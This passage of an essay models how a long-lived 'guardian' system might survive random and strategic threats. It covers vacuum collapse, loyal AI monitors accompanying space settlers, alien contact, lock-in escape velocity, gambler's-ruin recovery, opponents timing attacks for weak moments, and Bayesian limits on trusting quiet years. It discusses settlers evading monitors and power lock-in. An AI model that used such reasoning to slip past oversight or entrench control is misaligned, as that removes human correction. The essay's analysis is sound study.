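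The 20 respondents then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger a collapse if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance, while five put it at 90% or higher. The paper gives an average of 18.8%, but the answers it describes imply an average above 25%. Some of those who answered zero argued that the hot early universe, or some natural event since, would already have set off a collapse if anything could. Those who gave high answers reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics permit.

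That second argument skips a step, because a state can be consistent with the laws of physics even if nothing could produce it. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter. The argument from natural events is also incomplete. *Destroying the universe* points out that cosmic rays provide evidence about high-energy collisions between pairs of particles, but almost no evidence about a machine that brings a great many particles together in a carefully arranged way.

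It would probably take an arrangement of that kind. One route would need less than a kilojoule of energy for the bubble itself, about enough to lift a bag of sugar a hundred metres. But the bubble's particles would have to converge from all sides in a precisely coordinated wave, and no known method comes close to producing one. Even making a single particle of the required energy would take an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon. Another route, using tiny black holes, may not work and seems to require galaxy-scale engineering.

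*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a galactic civilisation could deliberately trigger a collapse by any of these routes at around 25%. This is one person's judgement and includes a guess about quantum gravity, which nobody understands well. But even a much lower figure would matter to a guardian that hoped to last billions of years. The essay concludes that if a collapse is possible, it would be unwise to let everyone settle space without restrictions.

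Some settlements could survive a collapse by staying ahead of it. In a simple model in the same essay, settlers spread outwards while some of the galaxies behind them set off bubbles. Settlers moving at nearly the speed of light can stay ahead of those bubbles, so the surviving share falls fairly slowly as the number of collapses rises. If they move a little too slowly, the bubbles reach even the frontier and almost nothing survives. The sooner a newly settled galaxy can trigger a collapse, the faster the settlers have to travel.

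People who worry about space settlement have listed other dangers on this scale. Someone might release self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, or create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Someone who wanted to end terrible suffering across a galaxy might trigger a catastrophe on purpose. There could also be dangers nobody has thought of. They argue that if enough independent civilisations last long enough, one of them will almost certainly destroy the rest.

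Each threat on the list is less alarming than the list as a whole. An advanced civilisation could watch for hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them while they were still few, though machines that multiplied unnoticed in empty regions would be harder to stop. Hostile superintelligences and aliens are a mortal danger to a whole galaxy mainly if attack is easier than defence, and the argument from distance suggests that it isn't. A leading advocate of caution now thinks that basic physics favours defenders in space, though nobody has established by how much. Vacuum collapse remains the most serious threat because a defensive advantage would not stop it.

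### Monitors for the settlers

A guardian could send loyal AIs with every group of settlers to stop them from building anything that might threaten everyone else. It should have time to prepare, because travel between stars is slow and difficult, and very capable AI will probably be developed before people attempt it. Later ships would be faster and might overtake any that left early without these AIs.

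Monitors would also change the arithmetic behind Ord's figure. A hundred billion settlements are a hundred billion times as dangerous as one only if they act independently. If the same AI supervises them all and makes the same decisions for each, then either all of them would allow a fatal experiment or none would, and the risk is much closer to that of a single settlement. Similarity between the supervisors helps here because a single failure is enough to cause disaster, whereas shared weaknesses were a problem for spare copies of a guardian because the guardian was lost only if every copy failed.

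The settlers would still differ, and some would look for ways around the monitors. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a guardian at one edge might not learn of a rebellion at the other for 100,000 years. Each monitor would therefore need to stay loyal without supervision from home, which makes drift inside the guardian harder to prevent. Finnveden and colleagues think that exact copying could keep even distant branches true to the original. If two branches met again after developing different methods, they could settle their differences by a procedure fixed before they separated.

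If a collapse can be triggered only with an accelerator millions of kilometres long, the monitors could watch for such machines and otherwise leave people alone. They could also limit how much energy any one group may control. But if a small laboratory were enough, the monitors would have to watch almost everything, and people would lose as much freedom as in the extreme version on Earth.

### When another civilisation might arrive

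A guardian can't supervise aliens or control their numbers and technology before it meets them. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated when that meeting might happen by modelling civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy.

Hanson and colleagues start from the same mathematics that Armitage and Doll used for cancer. If life has to pass n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear much later than we did. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that evolves on an empty-looking planet has to do so before then.

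Turning this into dates requires three numbers. The first is n, which is estimated from the timing of major events in the Earth's history, with 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The second is how often such civilisations appear, which is set by assuming that humanity's date of arrival is typical. The third is the speed of expansion, which is estimated from the fact that we see no alien regions in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, so if such civilisations are common, they probably expand at more than a third of the speed of light.

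The table gives the time until our descendants would meet another expanding civilisation, if they expand too. Each column shows the time by which they would have met one in that share of cases.

| Scenario | 1% of cases | 25% of cases | 75% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, expansion at half the speed of light | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| n = 12, expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

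A guardian that only had to last a million years could almost ignore aliens in either scenario. One that had to last a billion years would have a good chance of meeting some, and would probably meet them in the second scenario. If humanity stayed at home, the wait to meet them would be at least twice as long, because the aliens would have to cover the whole distance.

These figures are much less certain than they look. They assume that expanding civilisations exist, and the main evidence for such civilisations is that we seem to have arrived early. If most planets around long-lived stars are unsuitable for life, we may not be early, and that evidence would be weaker. The speed estimate also depends on alien regions being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space while leaving few visible signs. If so, an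 empty-looking sky would be much weaker evidence that nobody is on the way, and contact could come sooner than the table suggests. *AGI and Lock-in*, however, cites a later version of the model in which we will probably wait billions of years before we first see another civilisation.

If the guardian met an alien civilisation, the outcome would depend on the balance between attack and defence. The other civilisation could be hundreds of millions of years older, but if both had reached technological maturity, its age would not give it better weapons, though it might have far more resources. If occupied territory is easy to hold, each side could keep what it has, as Hanson and colleagues assume for simplicity when they estimate how many galaxies each civilisation ends up with. If territory is easy to destroy, the guardian might lose to a stronger neighbour however well it had controlled everyone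 at home. A civilisation that carelessly triggered a vacuum collapse could also destroy the guardian without ever meeting it.

The danger from aliens eventually ends. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. If a guardian controlled all of those few dozen by then, no outside civilisation could ever reach it, and neither could a vacuum collapse that began beyond them.

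## How random and strategic risks add up over time

A guardian faces random and strategic threats at the same time, so its prospects depend on their total. If r is the yearly hazard from random threats, λ is the number of attacks a year and p is the chance that an attack succeeds, the total hazard is

$$h(t) = r(t) + \lambda(t)\,p(t)$$

When hazards add together, the chances of surviving them multiply. For example, a guardian with a 90% chance of surviving random threats and an 80% chance of surviving its opponents has a 72% chance of surviving both.

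Suppose that attacks alone bring a hazard of 1% a year. If this never changes, the cumulative hazard after 1,000 years is 10, and the guardian has about a 0.005% chance of lasting that long. If the hazard halves every decade instead, its sum over all time is only

$$0.01 \times \frac{10}{\ln 2} \approx 0.14$$

which leaves an 87% chance of surviving every attack for ever. Half of that risk falls in the first decade.

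If we add a constant random hazard of one in a million per century, the figure Shulman suggested for a robust civilisation, it starts out a million times smaller than the hazard from attacks. But the hazard from attacks drops below it after about 200 years, and from then on random threats are the main danger. Over the very long run, the part of the hazard that falls most slowly determines the guardian's chance of survival, however small it was at the start. After a billion years, random threats have reduced that chance from 87% to 0.004%.

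### More rivals, and a decline that stops

Growth in the number of rivals can slow, stop or reverse this decline. Suppose p halves every decade. If the number of rivals doubles every 20 years, the hazard takes 20 years to halve, and the chance of surviving forever falls from 87% to 75%. If the number doubles every decade, the hazard stays constant. If it doubles every five years, the hazard doubles every decade, and the guardian has an even chance of lasting 25 years.

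Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considered people who could each end civilisation with an engineered microbe. If E people have that ability, and each has a chance P of using it in any year, on purpose or by accident, the median time to disaster is about 0.7/(EP) years. To gauge how large E could become, Sotos counted the people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000.

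If only 10,000 people had the ability and P were one in ten million, there would be a 1% chance of disaster within about ten years and a 50% chance within about 700. Growth in E shortens these times. If E grows by 1% a year, a median time to disaster of 600 years falls to about 195. Nobody knows P, so these figures are only illustrations.

Sotos also explains how the danger could persist even if defenders eventually counter every method of attack. If there are a million possible methods, and each takes a year to counter after it appears, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years.

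The decline in p may also stop. For example, the hazard from attacks might halve every decade but level off at one in a million a year because the guardian's upgrades keep adding flaws. The hazard would take about 133 years to reach that level, and nothing in the guardian's first few centuries would reveal the floor.

All the guardians in the table start with a hazard of 1% a year from attacks.

| What happens to the hazard | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
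|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 0.005% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| It halves every decade | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| p halves every decade, but rivals double every 20 years | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| p halves every decade, but rivals double every decade | 0.005% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| It halves every decade down to one in a million a year | 86% | 32% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| It halves every decade, with a constant random hazard of one in a million per century on top | 87% | 86% | 0.004% | 0 |

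### Lock-in escape velocity

A guardian may not need to know at the start how it will survive a billion years. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that short-term security can grow into permanent security, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, the leaders of a world government might at first be very likely to hold power for 10 years. They could use that time to make it very likely that they hold power for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40.

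MacAskill doesn't put a number on "very likely". If each doubling has a 99% chance of success, going from 10 years to 10 billion takes 30 doublings, and the chance of completing them all is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$$

The overall chance of survival depends heavily on the chance of surviving each doubling. If the chance per doubling is 99.9%, the overall chance is 97%. It falls to 21% if the chance per doubling is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

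A constant chance of failure per doubling of time is another form of the k/t hazard, here with k at about 0.0145, so over unlimited time the guardian is certain to fail. To have a chance of lasting forever, it must keep reducing the chance of failure per doubling. If that chance is 1% at the first doubling, 0.5% at the next, 0.25% at the one after, and so on, the total is about 2%, which leaves a 98% chance of never failing. If it falls more slowly, from 1% to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on, the guardian is still certain to fail eventually, but it has a 96% chance of reaching 10 billion years, which may be as long as anyone wants it to last.

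Even a constant 99% chance of survival is far better than Lindy's law implies. Under the power law in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, the chance that something will reach twice its current age is always less than 50%, and it is 25% if its expected remaining lifetime always equals its current age.

MacAskill is optimistic because control can deepen over time as well as last longer. A group might begin by staying in power and later fix particular laws in place. The essay suggests that if AI systems one day enforce institutions based on the US Constitution, which has lasted more than two centuries, the country's founders may have started such a process by writing liberal values into it.

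Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a gentler version, in which a country pauses AI development for a month and then extends the pause if its leaders find they need more time to think. An international convention could likewise adopt a constitution for one year and use the year to negotiate a better one. The same approach would make the first guardian much easier to design, because it would only have to last a decade or two and help its builders make its successor, rather than last a million years.

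Each period is twice as long as the last, so opponents have twice as long to attack. To keep a 99% chance of surviving each period, the guardian must halve its average yearly hazard from one period to the next. A 1% chance of failure allows a hazard of 0.1% a year in the first period, which lasts ten years, but only two in a trillion a year in the last, which lasts about five billion years. Opponents can also use quiet times to prepare. Escape velocity is plausible if the guardian spends its early years removing rivals and their means of attack, but much less so if it spends them in an evenly matched arms race.

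### When the guardian can recover from a loss

In the calculations so far, one successful attack destroys the guardian. Many real attacks would do less damage. A guardian might lose a data centre or a colony and later rebuild it.

The standard model for such contests is the gambler's ruin. A player stakes one unit in each round, wins or loses it, and must stop when nothing is left. Suppose the guardian wins each round with probability p, and let x be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its present level. It can do so by losing the next round, or by winning it and later falling two units, so

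$$x = (1-p) + p\,x^2$$

When p is more than one half, the solution is x = (1 − p)/p. To lose 20 units, the guardian has to fall by one unit 20 times, so its chance of ever being ruined is x²⁰. If it wins 55% of rounds, that chance is 1.8%. If it wins 51%, the chance is 45%, though a reserve of 100 units would reduce it to 1.8%. If it wins exactly half, x is 1, and ruin is certain however large the reserve, provided the opposition never runs out.

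The guardian's risk falls here even though it never gets better at fighting. After 100 rounds with a 55% chance of winning each, it has 30 units on average instead of 20, and a guardian with 30 units has only a 0.2% chance of ruin from then on. This is more hopeful than a level arms race.

However, the guardian has to save its winnings. If it can never hold more than 20 units, ruin is certain and comes after about 2,800 rounds on average. The stakes must also stay small. A gambler who raises the stakes in proportion to each new fortune, and doesn't lower them after a loss, will eventually go broke even in a favourable game. A guardian would make this mistake if it put every new colony under the same control system, because each colony would increase how much it could lose in a single break-in.

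A series of weak opponents can be as dangerous as one strong opponent. If a guardian with 99 units fights an opponent with one unit, and each round is a fair coin toss, the guardian has a 99% chance of winning all 100 units. But if new one-unit opponents keep appearing, the guardian is in effect fighting a single opponent with unlimited reserves. Its chance of defeating the first m of them is 99/(99 + m), which falls to 50% after 99 opponents and 1% after about 9,800.

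### Why the two hazards do not simply add

The formula at the start of this section keeps random failures and attacks separate. An opponent who strikes during random failures connects them. The hazard then has a third term:

$$h = r + \lambda p + f q$$

where f is the number of random failures a year that weaken the guardian without destroying it, and q is the chance that an opponent uses such a failure to finish the job.

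Suppose a random fault weakens the guardian on one day in every thousand. An attack has a 50% chance of success on a weak day and a 0.1% chance on any other. If one attack a year comes at a random moment, the hazard is 0.15% a year. If the opponent waits for weak days instead, it attacks about once every three years, but the hazard is 18% a year. Adding the risks as if attacks were timed independently of faults would miss more than 99% of this hazard. Preventing random faults is therefore worth more than it seems, since halving their number would also halve the danger from this opponent.

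Learning and hoarding make each year's risk depend on earlier years. Suppose an opponent finds one new flaw in the guardian each year and needs ten working flaws at once for a decisive attack. If the guardian independently finds and repairs 5% of the opponent's stock each year, the stock passes ten after about 14 years. There is no danger of a decisive attack before then, but a great deal afterwards. If the guardian repairs 20% a year, the stock levels off at about five, and a decisive attack is possible only if the opponent gets lucky. A constant yearly rate of attack would not describe either case.

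An opponent with a usable weapon still has to decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, model this choice for a government that knows a secret way into a rival's computers. The government knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake in later years. Two properties of the weapon matter. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if nobody uses it, and its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work after use. If the government attacks only when the stakes reach some threshold T, the weapon's value V satisfies

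$$V = \Pr(s \ge T)\,\big[G(T) + wSV\big] + \Pr(s < T)\,wPV$$

where s is this year's stakes, G(T) is the average gain when the government attacks, and w is the value today of a gain of one unit next year. The government then chooses the T that makes V as large as possible.

A weapon with low persistence is worth using at once. Waiting is better if the weapon will stay usable, using it would expose it, and a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. Suppose the yearly stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and the yearly discount factor w is 0.9. If a weapon stays usable indefinitely but works only once, its owner does best to wait for a 32, which takes six years on average. Criminals who steal credit card numbers face much the same stakes every year, so they have no reason to wait.

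The Stuxnet worm, which damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, fits Axelrod and Iliev's model fairly well. It relied on four unknown software flaws, and someone could have fixed any of them, so it wouldn't have stayed usable for long. It was also stealthy, speeding up centrifuges in short bursts, hiding the change from the control panel, and escaping detection for 17 months. The model predicts that a government would use such a weapon promptly, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did. During those 17 months, the plant's operators could easily have mistaken a strategic attack for a run of random faults.

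The model implies that a guardian will face the most dangerous attacks at the worst moments. Axelrod (1979) similarly argued in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* that national leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. In the Second World War, Britain ran captured German spies as double agents for years, and their apparent reliability helped mislead Hitler about the D-Day landings.

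As a partial remedy, Axelrod also suggests arranging events so that no single occasion matters much more than the others. For example, a treaty can divide a troop withdrawal into equal stages. A guardian could similarly replace its control systems a few at a time, rather than in one large changeover that an opponent might wait for.

Better searches for software flaws, like those of 2026, shorten the time that secret exploits stay usable. This helps the defender in the long run, but it also gives anyone with a stockpile of exploits a reason to use them before the flaws are fixed. A guardian that begins a thorough search of its own software should therefore expect more attacks for a while.

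### What quiet years show

A guardian has to estimate its own hazard, partly from its record. Strigini (2025) gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in a hundred chance. A passenger on a brand-new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is one of the bad 10%.

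A bad aircraft model would probably crash soon, so safe flights quickly make it less likely that the model is bad. After 1,000 safe flights, the estimated risk of a crash on the next one is about one in seven million. The estimate falls because the passengers have better evidence, even though the aircraft is no safer than it was on its first flight.

The same effect makes a mixture of fragile and robust civilisations seem to grow safer, a result that *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits to Vaupel and Yashin (1985). For a single guardian whose hazard rate is unknown, the possible rates take the place of the civilisations. Each year the guardian survives is stronger evidence against high rates than low ones, so the estimated hazard falls even if the true hazard is constant.

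Uncertainty about the hazard rate also changes the forecast. A guardian with a known hazard of 1% a year has a 0.005% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If its hazard is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero, the average is still 1%, but its chance of lasting that long is 50%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much confidence in future safety a clean record can justify, using self-driving vehicles as their example. They assume that engineers start with some confidence that the design contains no dangerous fault, and they assume the worst about everything else. If that initial confidence is 90%, a period without accidents supports 94% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be free of accidents. The length of that further period grows in proportion to the length of the record.

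This resembles lock-in escape velocity, except that the evidence of safety grows rather than the safety itself. That evidence is also of limited use for long predictions. To be 95% confident that a system will run for as long again as it already has, engineers need to have been 82% sure at the start that it was free of faults. To be 95% confident that it will run for a hundred times as long, they need to have been about 95% sure at the start, so the record has added almost nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) similarly finds that, over the very long run, the predicted chance of survival falls to the chance that the software contains no faults. A guardian's survival through its early centuries can't justify much confidence that it will last a billion years unless there was already good reason to think that its hazard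 would fall to zero.

An accident-free record justifies a shorter period of further operation when a fleet is growing. Suppose a year without accidents would justify operating a fleet of constant size for five more years. Bishop and colleagues find that if the fleet has instead grown steadily from nothing and continues to do so, the same year justifies only about a year and a half more. This would also apply to a guardian that kept adding colonies.

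All this assumes that failures occur independently at a fixed rate. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show that this assumption can make an assessment far too optimistic. Software failures often cluster, because the inputs that cause one failure tend to resemble those that cause the next. Software that fails often on average can therefore pass a very long series of tests. In the extreme case, a success always follows a success, so a million successful tests are no more informative than one. An assessor who allows for even a small chance of this may find that more successful tests raise confidence up to a point and then lower it.

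An opponent who deliberately waits can make a guardian look as safe as if it had no opponent. Suppose a guardian initially assigns a 45% chance to having no capable opponent, a 45% chance to having one who attacks at random, with a 5% chance of destroying it each year, and a 10% chance to having one who will prepare for at least a century. After 100 quiet years, the chance of a random attacker falls to about 0.5%, while the chance of no capable opponent rises to 81% and the chance of a patient one rises to 18%. The quiet years don't help the guardian distinguish between these last two possibilities, because both predict a quiet century. It could learn more by inspecting places where an opponent might be preparing.

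### The existential risk and growth model

The model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented at the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting shows how a hazard might fall fast enough without anyone aiming at permanent survival. The yearly hazard in their main version is

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\alpha}\, x_t^{\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, which grows at a steady rate, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. The constant α measures how much new technology adds to the danger, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it.

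Long-run survival is possible under two conditions. The first is that β exceeds α, which means people can use the gains from new technology to reduce the hazard without consuming less than before. The second is that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, must be greater than 1. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are rich or poor, and when γ is higher, the doubling adds less for the rich.

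If γ is above 1, a planner who weighs consumption against safety will eventually reduce the hazard by a fixed percentage each year, which keeps the total hazard over time finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only as k/t, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level above zero, so in both cases catastrophe is eventually certain.

In a simulation with γ at 1.5, technology growing by 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, the hazard peaks in about 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. In the long run, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, and the sacrifices of consumption needed to reduce it become extreme. A thousand years after the peak, people would consume thousands of times as much as before, but only a few millionths of what they could.

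The simulated 65% leaves out natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. At that limit, only about a third of the civilisations that avoided every man-made catastrophe would last a million years. The result also depends on growth never ending. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and fell at the simulated rate for 1,000 years before technology matured, it would then stay at about 0.002% a year, and civilisation would last about another 55,000 years on average.

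Faster growth usually improves the odds in the model, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A sudden ten-year leap today would raise the 65% by about 0.7 percentage points. This reasoning applies to accidents and to opponents who need a certain number of years to prepare at each level, but not to opponents whose preparations speed up along with everyone else's technology.

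The hazard in this model depends only on technology and on how much people sacrifice for safety, so the same values of A and x always give the same risk, whatever anyone has learned from past attacks. The exponent α allows new technology to make attackers more dangerous, but the model has no opponent who studies the safety measures and looks for a way around them.

Such an opponent would make each sacrifice less effective, which is roughly equivalent to lowering β. In the simulation, β is 2 and α is 1. If opponents adapted enough to reduce β to 1.5, the hazard would eventually fall by 0.25% a year instead of 0.4%. If they reduced β to 1, the same as α, people could no longer lower the hazard without lowering their consumption, and further growth would not help.
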